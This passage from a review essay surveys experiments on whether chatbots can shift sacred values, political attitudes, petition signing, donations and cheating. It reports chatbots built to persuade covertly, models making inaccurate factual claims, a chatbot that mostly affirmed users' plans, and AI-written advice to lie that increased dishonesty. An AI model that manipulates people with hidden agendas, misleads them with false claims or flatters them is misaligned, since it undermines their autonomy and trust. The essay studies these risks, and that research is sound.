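Both sides can be right about the people they studied. Atran's review suggests that what someone will give up for a value depends both on whether she calls it sacred and on *identity fusion*, a feeling of oneness with a group so strong that she no longer separates her own identity from the group's. In two Moroccan neighbourhoods with a history of militant recruitment, residents' average willingness to make serious sacrifices for Islamic law was above the midpoint of the scale only among those who held it sacred and were also fused with a close group of comrades. In Spain, even people who held democracy sacred and were fused with their country averaged below the midpoint.

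An American who finds kidney sales repugnant probably would not be betraying a family, a nation or dead comrades by changing her mind. So even if Sheen's chatbot did shift some sacred values, the result may be weak evidence about values that a community has fought over.

### What people think their peers would do

Hamid, Pretus and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values*, tested whether the apparent opinion of a person's own community could influence such commitments. After long fieldwork among Pakistani immigrants in Barcelona, they recruited 30 men who supported Lashkar-et-Taiba, the militant group behind the 2008 Mumbai attacks. For each man, they chose six values he held sacred and six he did not, on subjects such as Kashmir and caricatures of Muhammad. The men rated their willingness to fight and die for each value from 1 to 7, averaging 6.6 for sacred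 values and 3.8 for the others.

In a brain scanner, each man then saw his own rating next to a supposed average for Barcelona's Pakistani community, which Hamid and colleagues had invented. Some of these averages matched his rating and others were two points lower. When the men rated the values again after the scan, their willingness to fight and die had moved towards the lower figures. The effect was about the same for sacred and non-sacred values, even though the men reported more outrage when their peers seemed less committed to a sacred one.

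With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference between the two kinds of value. The second ratings also came straight after the scan, so they do not show whether the change lasted. Six months later, Hamid and colleagues reached 18 of the men and found that they still mostly regarded the same values as sacred. The men seem to have kept their values and changed only how far they said they would go to defend them. According to Hamid and colleagues, research on former extremists shows a similar pattern, in that they often stop fighting for a cause while still believing in it.

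Atran lists resistance to social influence as a feature of sacred values. But Hamid and colleagues counted a value as sacred only if the man's position had already proved immune to both social influence and material offers. So the finding that some sacred values resist peer opinion is partly a result of how researchers select them. The drop in willingness to fight is more informative, because the selection did not determine whether it would occur.

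### Refusing payment and refusing argument

Someone who won't give up a value for money may still be persuaded to give it up. A believer might refuse any sum to renounce his religion and later lose his faith after reading a book. To accept the money, he would have to act against a value he still holds, while an argument gives him a reason to stop holding it. In some of the studies that Atran reviews, researchers offered people real money to write "I don't believe in God" on a piece of paper, in private, and then burn it. Refusing shows how seriously a person takes the value, but not how he would respond to a good argument against it.

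Ginges and colleagues also tested no arguments. They changed the terms of a deal, and no version gave settlers a reason to think the land was not sacred. The backfire they found is good evidence that material offers can harden opposition, but much weaker evidence about what a chatbot could do.

Incentives and utilitarian arguments overlap as forms of pressure because both appeal to benefits. In two of Ginges and colleagues' experiments, the added incentive was a life of peace and prosperity, free from the threat of violence, rather than money. Absolutists reacted badly to this too. A chatbot that listed the benefits of giving up land could provoke the same anger, even though it was offering reasons rather than payment.

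Sheen's utilitarian chatbot caused no such backlash on average. Few participants may have held a sacred value about kidneys, or those who did may also have regarded patients' lives as sacred and come to see the choice as tragic. A backlash among absolutists could also have gone unnoticed if the chatbot persuaded enough other people. Sheen could have checked by asking participants beforehand whether any benefit could justify a kidney market.

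## Partisan attitudes

Many people believe that arguments cannot change partisans' minds. Psychologists call one possible reason *politically motivated reasoning*, in which people judge evidence partly by whether it suits their political side. For example, a voter who reads that crime fell under the other party may look for flaws in the figures that she would have overlooked if her own party had been in power. If this is right, a chatbot's facts and arguments should have little effect on partisan attitudes.

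Studies of political persuasion by chatbots have used much larger samples than studies of moral dilemmas, so their results are more precise. But many of the political views tested concern which policy works best rather than what is right or wrong.

### Policy questions in Britain

The largest project, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), had 76,977 adults in the UK talk with one of 19 language models. In each conversation, the model argued for one of 707 positions on subjects such as healthcare, immigration and national security, balanced between left-wing and right-wing. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

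The conversations shifted opinion by an average of 9.4 points compared with the control group, and by 15.2 points among people who had initially disagreed, whose opinions could also shift further. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would shift opinion by 15.9 points overall and by 26.1 points among people who had initially disagreed.

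A 200-word text by GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points and a conversation with the same model shifted it by about 9, so much of the effect did not depend on conversation. Argyle and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that interaction or personal tailoring made AI more persuasive than a single generic message. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose sample was large enough to detect a three-point difference, found that tailoring added only about half a point.

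A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect, or roughly three to four points, of talking to GPT-4o remained. That is stronger evidence of a lasting change than Sheen's experiment on kidney markets provides.

### Facts against moral appeals

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly told the models to use one of eight strategies. The most persuasive was to supply facts and evidence, which shifted opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. *Moral reframing* and *deep canvassing* both did worse than that basic instruction. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of values the listener already holds. For example, a chatbot might tell a patriotic voter that her country should accept refugees because it has a proud history of sheltering them. In deep canvassing, the persuader listens without judging and asks about personal experience.

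The strategies that produced more checkable claims persuaded people more, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The claims themselves may not be the cause, because a model told to use evidence may also sound more expert. But when Lin and colleagues stopped chatbots from using facts and evidence in conversations about elections, persuasion fell by more than half, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters with real and fabricated facts*. Facts can also change beliefs without an attempt to persuade. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI that only supplied facts and counterarguments lowered belief in conspiracy theories by 11.6 points, and researchers detected no difference between this AI and a version that tried to persuade.

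Many of the models' claims were wrong. Hackenburg and colleagues used a language model to check them, and compared a sample of its ratings with those of professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of all the claims as accurate. For a March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share was 62% when the model was told to use facts and 78% otherwise. The false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive, because telling one model to invent evidence did not detectably increase its effect. They were more likely a by-product of making so many claims.

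This complicates the distinction between persuasion and deference. Someone who hears 20 factual claims in nine minutes cannot check most of them. She may weigh the argument herself, as Landes and colleagues' bicycle buyer did, but she has to take the chatbot's word for the facts the argument depends on.

Facts can also change a policy view without changing the moral view behind it. A voter who supports rent control to help poor tenants, for example, may turn against it if a chatbot convinces her that it reduces the number of homes for rent. In the footbridge case, the facts are already given, so a chatbot has fewer to add. The advantage of information over moral appeals may therefore not extend to moral dilemmas.

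The choice of issues limits the results further. For the first ten issues, Hackenburg and colleagues picked positions with moderate public support so that opinion could move either way. GPT-4o then wrote many of the others to lean left or right, covering 15 areas of British political debate. The public already disagrees on these questions. A rule that almost everyone accepts, such as the rule against killing an innocent person, would fit poorly among them. The experiments show that argument can move people on contested questions but provide little evidence about shared prohibitions.

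### Candidates and a ballot measure

Hackenburg and colleagues left out topics that named individual people. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) studied preferences between candidates, which are closer to political allegiance. Before the 2024 US election, they randomly assigned more than 2,000 Americans to talk with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Participants rated their preference from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump).

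AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes with a pro-Harris chatbot. Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump chatbot moved just over two points towards Trump. Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs*, republished by Brewminate, reports average shifts of about ten points before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. In a smaller experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, chatbots moved opinion by roughly 10 to 14 points.

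The table compares these shifts with those on British policy.

| Subject of the conversation | Average shift on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Harris or Trump, Harris supporters | just over 2 |
| Harris or Trump, likely Trump voters | 3.9 |
| 707 policy positions, UK | 9.4 |
| Candidates in Canada and Poland | about 10 |
| Legalising psychedelics, Massachusetts | about 10 to 14 |

Attitudes toward American presidential candidates moved least, and those toward the drug policy moved most. But Canadian and Polish voters moved about as far on candidates as British participants did on policy, so these results don't show that people's views are easier to change on policies than on candidates.

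One possible reason is how much voters already knew. By November 2024, Americans had been hearing about Trump as a politician for nine years, whereas Mark Carney, the Liberal candidate in Canada, entered electoral politics only in 2025. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which voters were easier to persuade about candidates they knew less about. Party division may also matter. PsyPost notes that opinion on the psychedelics measure was less divided by party than opinion on the presidential race. The experiments took place in different countries at different times, so comparing them cannot show which explanation is right.

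Even the American shift was about four times the average effect of the political advertisements that researchers tested in 2016 and 2020. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that chatbots also beat campaign videos on immigration, though the videos lasted a minute at most and the conversations could last more than eight. Length alone is unlikely to explain chatbots' persuasiveness, because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that they can also persuade more effectively than expert humans in a text conversation.

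Lin and colleagues also asked participants what they would do if the election were held that day, since a shift on a preference scale matters less if nobody votes differently. After talking to the pro-Harris chatbot, the share who said they would vote for Harris rose by 2.1 percentage points. The pro-Trump chatbot raised Trump's share by 1.4 points. In Canada, the increases were 5.0 points for Carney and 7.2 for his Conservative opponent, Pierre Poilievre. When the pro-Poilievre chatbot had to avoid facts and evidence, it raised his share by only 2.5 points.

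Some of these extra votes came from people who already supported the candidate. In the United States, chatbots arguing for a candidate made that candidate's supporters say they were more likely to vote, by 2.6 points among Trump supporters and 2.4 among Harris supporters. They had no detectable effect on how likely the other candidate's supporters said they were to vote. Lin and colleagues conclude that the conversations mostly changed preferences among opponents and mostly increased turnout intentions among supporters.

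About a third of the initial change in opinion remained when Lin and colleagues contacted participants again weeks later, according to PsyPost. A likely Trump voter who first moved by the average amount would still show a shift of a little over one point.

### Transgender rights

Views on transgender rights are partisan in the United States, and many people on both sides see the issue as a moral one. *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could increase support for these rights by appealing to a person's own moral values. In November 2024, the study randomly assigned 2,877 Americans to talk with GPT-4o or to have no conversation.

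All participants first completed a questionnaire about five moral concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. The chatbot then argued for transgender rights by appealing to the concerns that mattered most to the person it was talking to. After about six exchanges, the chatbot group supported transgender rights more than the control group did, by 0.09 to 0.29 standard deviations depending on the measure. A week later, the difference had shrunk substantially. Human canvassers had a more lasting effect in an earlier experiment that Crabtree and colleagues cite, where doorstep conversations reduced hostility to transgender people for at least three months.

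Uneven dropout makes even the immediate effect harder to interpret. In the chatbot group, 12.2% of participants left before the end of the first survey, compared with 1.5% of the control group. If opponents of transgender rights were more likely to leave, average support would rise without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a group's support averages 50 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 25. If 12% leave and their average is 30, the average among the rest is 52.7, an apparent gain of 0.11 standard deviations. Crabtree and colleagues had measured everyone's support beforehand, and the effect remained after they adjusted for the differences. Dropout is therefore unlikely to explain the whole effect, although such adjustments can account only for characteristics the researchers measured.

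The result is compatible with Hackenburg and colleagues' finding that moral reframing was a weak strategy. Crabtree and colleagues compared moral arguments to having no conversation, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared them to other ways of arguing, so moral arguments can have an effect and still be less effective than facts.

Within the chatbot group, opinions changed more when the chatbot's arguments matched the participant's values more closely. Crabtree and colleagues treat this as suggestive, because they did not randomise how close the match was. People who were more open to persuasion may, for example, have written fuller replies that helped the chatbot find suitable arguments. A second chatbot that argued for transgender rights without tailoring its moral appeals would have tested directly whether tailoring made the arguments more persuasive.

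The effect seems to have faded faster than the effects on views about British policy. This could mean people return more readily to attitudes tied to morality or identity. But the experiments used different questions and kinds of control group, and one issue is not enough to establish a pattern.

### Conceding slowly

People may also resist during a conversation and still change their minds by the end. Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026), in *The persuasive power of large language models does not depend on their perceived national origin*, had 403 Americans debate GPT-4o, which argued against their initial position. Some debated whether government surveillance is necessary for national security, and others whether social media makes people stupid. Liu and colleagues told half of the participants that an American company had developed the chatbot and the other half that a Chinese company had.

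Liu and colleagues scored the position expressed in each of the three messages a participant sent. People moved towards the chatbot's position more slowly when they discussed surveillance than the other topic, but attitudes changed substantially on both, whichever country the chatbot supposedly came from. People with high *collective narcissism*, a defensive belief in their own nation's greatness, changed less, and this also did not depend on the chatbot's supposed nationality.

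The experiment is weak evidence about politics in general because it used only one political topic and one non-political topic. Surveillance also divides Americans less neatly by party than a presidential election does. The chatbot always argued against the participant's first answer, and there was no control group that heard no argument, so some of the change could be regression to the mean. That effect may have been larger for one topic if people's answers to it were less stable.

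### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In all of these experiments, researchers chose the subject and made sure that people discussed it. Outside a study, people may never raise it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when a chatbot has to wait for the subject to come up. Kalla randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups:

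- The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject arose naturally.
- The second used an ordinary chatbot.
- The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. An effect that sounds modest in standard deviations can change many answers when many people are near the dividing line.

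If the three groups were about equal in size, each had roughly 1,000 people. That is too few to distinguish an effect of 0.034 from zero with much confidence, but enough to rule out an effect near 0.36.

To be persuaded, a person must first receive an argument and then accept it, a distinction that the 2025 paper *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose...* applies to political persuasion by AI. If an argument has no effect on people who never receive it, the average effect on a whole group is:

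average effect = share who receive the argument × average effect on those who receive it

Nearly everyone in the open conversation received the argument, but with the hidden chatbot, only people who mentioned the policy did. If the hidden arguments worked as well as the open conversation on everyone who received them, reaching just 9.4% of participants would produce the observed average (0.094 × 0.36 = 0.034). They may instead have reached everyone but had about a tenth of the effect. We can't tell from the average alone which of these explanations, or which combination of them, is correct.

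If the arguments worked but rarely came up, a chatbot that steered conversations towards the policy could be much more persuasive. If people heard the arguments and were unmoved, steering would achieve little and might make the attempt to persuade them obvious.

Hidden arguments may be weaker partly because they have less room for facts. A chatbot answering a passing question about prices cannot easily add 20 facts about economic policy without seeming to lecture, and conversations full of facts were the most persuasive in Britain. Timing probably mattered too. Some of the hidden arguments may have come weeks before the final survey, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' study more than half the effect disappeared within a month. The open conversation came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade. It also made the aim plain, so a demand effect may have added to its result.

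Kalla argues that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because chatbots cannot force people into openly persuasive conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues also question whether people would choose to have long, demanding political discussions with an AI. Tadepalli (2026) observes in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the experiments are impressive but evidence that AI persuasion works outside them is lacking. But small changes spread over many private conversations would be hard to observe, so Kalla's experiment is stronger evidence than the absence of known cases.

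The result can be applied to moral views only with caution, because both parts of the formula could differ. Many people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, but they ask for advice about quarrels, promises and family obligations. A chatbot with a hidden moral agenda would therefore have more opportunities to influence judgments of everyday conduct, but very few to argue for pushing a stranger off a bridge.

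Sheen's chatbot changed attitudes to kidney markets about as much as attitudes to free trade, although people might accept moral arguments less readily than economic ones because learning new facts is less likely to settle a moral question. Attitude change on an economic policy may therefore be a reasonable guide to how far one open conversation can shift a loosely held moral view, but it is a much worse guide for sacred values.

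### Changing a view without changing sides

Partisans can be persuaded on particular issues, but their allegiance is harder to change. British participants who disagreed with a position moved 15 points towards it on average, and chatbots persuaded them with the kind of evidence that motivated reasoning should have led them to dismiss. A Trump supporter who begins at 90 on Lin and colleagues' scale and moves by the average amount ends at about 86, still firmly supporting Trump.

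People can change their minds about a policy without becoming less loyal to their party. A Republican who comes to favour legal psychedelics can remain a Republican, and her feelings about Democrats may not change either. Argyle and colleagues found that AI messages made some people's views more moderate and shifted support towards candidates who shared the views the messages promoted. The messages had weaker and less consistent effects on people's willingness to extend democratic fairness to their political opponents.

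Arguments may also make people less certain without persuading them. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations lowered people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they could raise it. This can be consistent with the American election experiment, in which chatbots made supporters say they were more likely to vote, because someone can become more eager to vote for a candidate without becoming more certain about any policy.

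Allegiance can still affect whether people listen. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) found that ChatGPT became less persuasive once people had read that it was biased against their party. Telling people that a chatbot was Chinese had no such effect in Liu and colleagues' study. The two messages named different groups, and only the first alleged bias, but the comparison suggests that partisans may resist a chatbot more when they see it as working for the other side than when they merely disagree with its argument. Most of the chatbots in these experiments had no party label, so the results may overstate how well a chatbot openly run by one party would persuade the other party's supporters.

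## Whether conduct follows: petitions, donations and cheating

Almost every experiment described so far measured what people said, but nursing home residents' safety depends on what staff do. A carer may come to rate hitting a resident as slightly less wrong without ever doing it, or may hit one on a bad day despite firmly condemning it. Changes in moral ratings are therefore only indirect evidence that a norm protects people less. A few experiments have directly measured acts such as signing petitions, donating money and lying for money.

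### Signing a petition

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had 14,779 UK adults talk with a language model for about seven minutes. The model had instructions to get them to sign a real petition, on a subject such as nuclear weapons or the treatment of sows, without revealing this aim. A control group talked with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. A signature counted only if the participant went to a separate website, entered their name and email address, agreed to receive emails from the organisation behind the petition and submitted the form.

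The conversations raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by 19.7 in the second, which used newer models and different instructions. Participants in the first experiment were also 11.3 points more likely to leave money with the organisation when they could switch it to another charity.

Acts that required participants to give up money or make an effort seem to have changed less, although these were measured in different units. People gave the organisation an extra 4.9% of a bonus they could have kept, or about 8 pence. In a dull task that raised money for it, they made 2.3 more clicks out of a possible 100. That difference could have been due to chance when the petition on child poverty was left out of the analysis.

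### Changing minds and getting signatures

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues gave the models one of eight strategies. One was to supply facts about the issue, which had worked best in the British experiments on 707 policy positions. Others included stirring up emotion, drawing people into a series of small commitments, and helping them plan when and how they would sign. A combined strategy let the model use any of these.

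Facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 21.2 for planning and 23.7 for the combined strategy. Across the eight strategies, the effects on support for the petition and on signing had a correlation of only 0.18. In the first experiment, the correlation was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and instructions.

These correlations are weaker evidence than they look. With eight strategies, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship is possible. All eight strategies also had fairly similar effects on signing, which leaves little variation for attitudes to explain. Because the correlations compare strategies, they cannot show whether the people who changed their minds were the ones who signed.

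Attitudes changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already did. Suppose 100 people talk to a chatbot about pig farming, and 50 of them already support the petition, 15 of whom would sign without the conversation. If the chatbot gets another 15 supporters to sign, the signing rate rises by 15 percentage points although nobody has changed their mind. A different chatbot might move the other 50 people from 3 to 4 on a seven-point scale of support. Average support would rise by half a point, but these people would only be at the midpoint and might still not sign.

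### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, compared AI with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants had a text conversation with an AI or a human, without being told which, about one of ten policies, such as raising the UK's state pension age. They rated their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100 before and after. The table shows how far each group of human persuaders shifted opinion, compared with a neutral chat, and how much further AI shifted it.

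| Human persuaders | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the issues for everyone, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave 43 of them two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. The tool let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After coaching, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, an improvement that could be due to chance, and AI in the same experiment still shifted it by 4.1 points more.

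The AI's advantage seems to come from the speed and length of its replies. They averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6), and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. The test changed speed and length together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

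Most of AI's effect on opinion did not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants about the same policies again in September 2026, typically five to ten months after the conversations, the effect had fallen to 1.9 points.

### Raising money for charity

If AI wins arguments by supplying more information, and information is least effective at getting petition signatures, AI might lose its advantage when the goal is to get people to act. The fourth experiment tested this with donations. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm whose team had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The AI persuader was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. After the conversation, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

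In the first version of the paper, AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence compared with a neutral chat, and the canvassers raised it by 6.4 pence. In a revised version, the figures are 21.3 and 6.6 pence. AI was about three times as effective in both versions, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect was barely distinguishable from zero. The difference between the two effects is more certain. In the first version it was 10.8 pence, with a 95% confidence interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

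The contest suited the AI because it took place in text and the stakes were low. Rapport may count for more when a canvasser meets someone face to face. The AI also did not seem to create a habit of giving, since Hackenburg and colleagues no longer detected any effect on donations when participants received a new £1 bonus about four and a half months later. According to a summary by Maier and colleagues, Babin and Chauhan (2026), in *Chatbot or Humanaut?*, found that AI advice made people less generous than human advice did in economic games.

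Claude had also been instructed to raise money, unlike an ordinary chatbot. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested a chatbot without that goal on 572 people. Participants decided how they would split a £97 lottery prize, if they won it, between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Those who first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5 gave £25.80 on average, compared with £28.30 for those who discussed it with another participant and £30.40 for those who discussed it with nobody. These differences could be due to chance. The reported statistics imply that, compared with no advice, ChatGPT's effect was between a fall of about £10 and a rise of about £1, so it may have made people less generous and very probably did not make them much more generous.

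Participants nevertheless rated ChatGPT as much more convincing than the human advisers (*d* = 0.91). ChatGPT may have had so little effect partly because it affirmed the participant's plan in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. When Maier and colleagues put the decision to the model directly, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. When it suggested an amount to a participant, the average was £36.70. A model's answers to direct questions from researchers may therefore be a poor guide to the advice it gives users.

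### Advice to cheat

*Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023) tested the effect of advice to break the moral rule against lying for money. In the study, 1,817 people rolled a die in private and reported the result. A report of one was worth 50 pence and a report of six was worth £3, though only a randomly chosen tenth of participants received the money. Nobody could check an individual report, but if everyone told the truth, the reports would average about 3.5, so a higher average shows that some people lied.

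Most participants first read a short text that encouraged them either to report honestly or to report a higher number. Other people wrote some of the texts, and the rest were generated by GPT-J, a small open-source language model that Leib and colleagues had trained on the human-written ones. The table shows the results for people who read GPT-J's texts without knowing whether a human or an AI had written them.

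| Advice | Average report | Share reporting a six |
|---|---|---|
| Expected if everyone is honest | 3.50 | 17% |
| No advice | 3.98 | 21% |
| AI advice to be honest | 4.00 | 22% |
| AI advice to be dishonest | 4.59 | 32% |

AI advice to lie increased lying, while AI advice to be honest had no detectable effect. Human-written advice had about the same effects, and telling participants whether a person or an AI had written the advice made no difference to what they reported.

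The share of reported sixes gives a rough idea of how many people the advice corrupted. If everyone who rolled a six reported it, then about 5% of those who rolled something else claimed a six without advice, and about 19% did so after AI advice to lie. The other 81% of those who got that advice told the truth or a smaller lie, such as reporting a two as a five.

The finding that honest advice did not reduce cheating is less certain. Without advice, the average report was only 0.48 above what honest reporting would produce, so honest advice could not have lowered it by more than that. The 95% confidence interval for its effect runs from a fall of 0.28 to a rise of 0.31, so honest advice could have removed more than half of the excess without Leib and colleagues detecting it.

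However, an earlier experiment, reported in *The corruptive force of AI-generated advice* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2021), supports the one-sided pattern. In it, 1,572 people did a two-person version of the task, in which both players earned money only if their reports matched. Advice came from GPT-2, another early language model. Among the players who reported first, the average report rose from 4.22 to 4.99 after advice to lie and stayed at 4.22 after advice to be honest.

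Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments with a current model. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reanalysed the data from the 2023 paper and confirmed its main findings. That makes an error in the analysis unlikely, but it does not show how new participants would respond. The Max Planck Society's *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty* describes research on whether people cheat more when an AI does the task for them, not on whether a chatbot can argue them into cheating. Over 84% of participants were dishonest when they only had to set the AI a goal.

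GPT-J and GPT-2 were far weaker than today's models, and participants read a fixed text instead of having a conversation. Better arguments might persuade more people to lie. But if the advice works mainly by giving people an excuse, a more capable model may not be much more effective, since even a weak one can write "everyone does it".

### Advice as an excuse

Leib and colleagues found some evidence for the excuse explanation. People who knew where their advice came from rated lying about the roll as more justifiable after dishonest advice than after honest advice (41 against 28 on a scale from 0 to 100). Both averages were below the midpoint, so the advice does not seem to have convinced most people that lying was fine. But participants gave these ratings after reporting their number, so some may have lied first and decided afterwards that it was justifiable.

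Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025), in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, tested whether people accept advice from an AI or a person as an excuse for selfishness. Participants had either kept 100 points, which were worth real money, or kept 60 and given 40 to an environmental cause. Another 633 people, all American, could then spend up to 20 of their own points to punish each choice, and each point they spent took three from the other person.

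Punishers spent an average of 5.41 points punishing a selfish choice made without advice. They spent 4.34, about a fifth less, when advice had recommended the selfish choice, and 6.12 when the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the advice came from GPT-4 or a human made no detectable difference. The punishers knew what the advice had recommended but did not read it, so its arguments cannot have persuaded them.

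This matters for protective norms because the prospect of punishment helps enforce them. The chatbot that Teng and colleagues tested did not significantly lower punishment ratings, but those ratings cost participants nothing. Here, people gave up less of their own money to punish someone if that person had followed advice.

### Giving and breaking a prohibition

Someone who signs a petition she already supports, or gives 20 pence to help children, is acting on values she holds. A persuader can succeed by making the act seem easy or urgent, without changing any moral belief. A carer who never hits residents does not already support hitting them, so a persuader would have to weaken his belief in the rule against it, convince him that this case is an exception or give him an excuse. Helping him plan when and how to act, which worked well for petitions, would do none of these.

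The die-rolling task comes closer because it involves a real prohibition. But the lie cost only the researchers money, and some participants lied without any encouragement. Leib and colleagues' results therefore show that advice can make people more likely to break a rule that some already break for money. They are much weaker evidence about rules against seriously hurting someone, which researchers cannot ethically test by letting participants break them.

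Personal gain may also explain why advice worked in opposite directions across experiments. In Wolff's sacrificial dilemmas, only advice to keep the rule changed people's choices, whereas in the die-rolling task only advice to lie had a detectable effect. Participants gained nothing by choosing to sacrifice a stranger, but someone who rolled a one could gain £2.50 by reporting a six. Advice to lie gave them permission to do what they already had a reason to do, and selfish advice may have done the same in the laptop dilemma.

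Average effects also mean different things for donations and prohibitions. A charity appeal that fails with 95 people out of 100 still raises money from the other five. If five carers out of 100 start hitting residents, the residents are in danger, even though the average carer has hardly changed.

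## What separates the judgments that moved from those that held

The table compares the main experiments and gives each shift as an effect size (*d*) where the published figures allow. For yes-or-no answers, *d* is roughly 0.55 times the natural logarithm of the odds ratio. For example, Wolff's odds ratio of 1.75 has a logarithm of 0.56, so *d* is about 0.3.

| Judgment tested | People | Model and exposure | Shift | What remained later | Main weakness |
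|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing the stranger, US | 767 | Early ChatGPT, one short text | 0.9 between opposite advice | – | No group without advice |
| Pushing the stranger, Japan | About 113 per group | GPT-4, one short text | None detected | – | Could miss a small effect |
| Moral dilemmas, Germany | 1,168 | ChatGPT, two or three sentences | 0.3 towards the rule, 0 towards results | – | Many already chose results |
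| Sacrificial dilemmas, US | 274 | GPT-4o, 20 conversations | 0.77 deontological, 0.67 utilitarian | Over 70% after two weeks, in a related experiment | People may have copied verdicts |
| Everyday wrongs, Hong Kong | 53 | Chatbot, five minutes per case | 0.95 stricter, 0.45 more lenient | Unclear | Regression to the mean |
| Keeping a promise or taking more money | 663 | GPT-4o, one recommendation | 7 to 10 points out of 100 | – | People could supply their own reasons |
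| Kidney market, US | 632 | GPT-3.5, four minutes | 0.42 | 0.14 after seven weeks (could be chance) | No measure of who held a sacred value |
| Policies, UK | 76,977 | 19 models, nine minutes | 9.4 points out of 100 | 36% to 42% after a month | Questions already in dispute |
| Harris or Trump, US | Over 2,000 | Chatbot, six minutes | 2 to 4 points out of 100 | About a third, weeks later | Voters already knew both candidates |
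| Transgender rights, US | 2,877 | GPT-4o, six exchanges | 0.09 to 0.29 | Much less after a week | Uneven dropout |
| Economic policy | 3,160 | Hidden arguments for eight weeks, or one open conversation | 0.03 hidden, 0.36 open | – | Unclear how many people met the hidden arguments |
| Lying about a die roll | 1,817 | GPT-J, one short text | 0.3 after advice to lie, 0 after advice to be honest | – | Only the researchers lost money |
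| Giving to charity, UK | Part of 6,923 | Claude Opus 4.6, one conversation | 21 pence out of £1 | None detected after four and a half months | Low stakes |

These shifts can't be used to rank the judgments by how firmly people hold them. The American footbridge figure is large partly because it compares people who read opposite advice, while the kidney figure compares people who heard an argument with people who did not. If advice to push and advice not to push each produced half the footbridge gap, each alone would have an effect of about 0.45, close to the kidney result.

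Most rows also differ in topic, model and method at once. If utilitarian inclination rose more than support for kidney markets, for example, the difference could come from the judgment, the model, the length of exposure or how researchers scored the answers. Comparisons within a single experiment, such as Wolff's comparison of advice favoring the rule with advice favoring results, are much safer.

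Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared their sacrificial dilemmas with other measures of moral judgment, and the dilemmas did not stand out as less stable. This is a reason to keep them in the same table, even though they are hard by design and might seem likely to produce unusually changeable answers.

### Facts

Perhaps judgments move when they depend on a factual belief that a chatbot can change. If so, they should hold when people already have all the relevant facts.

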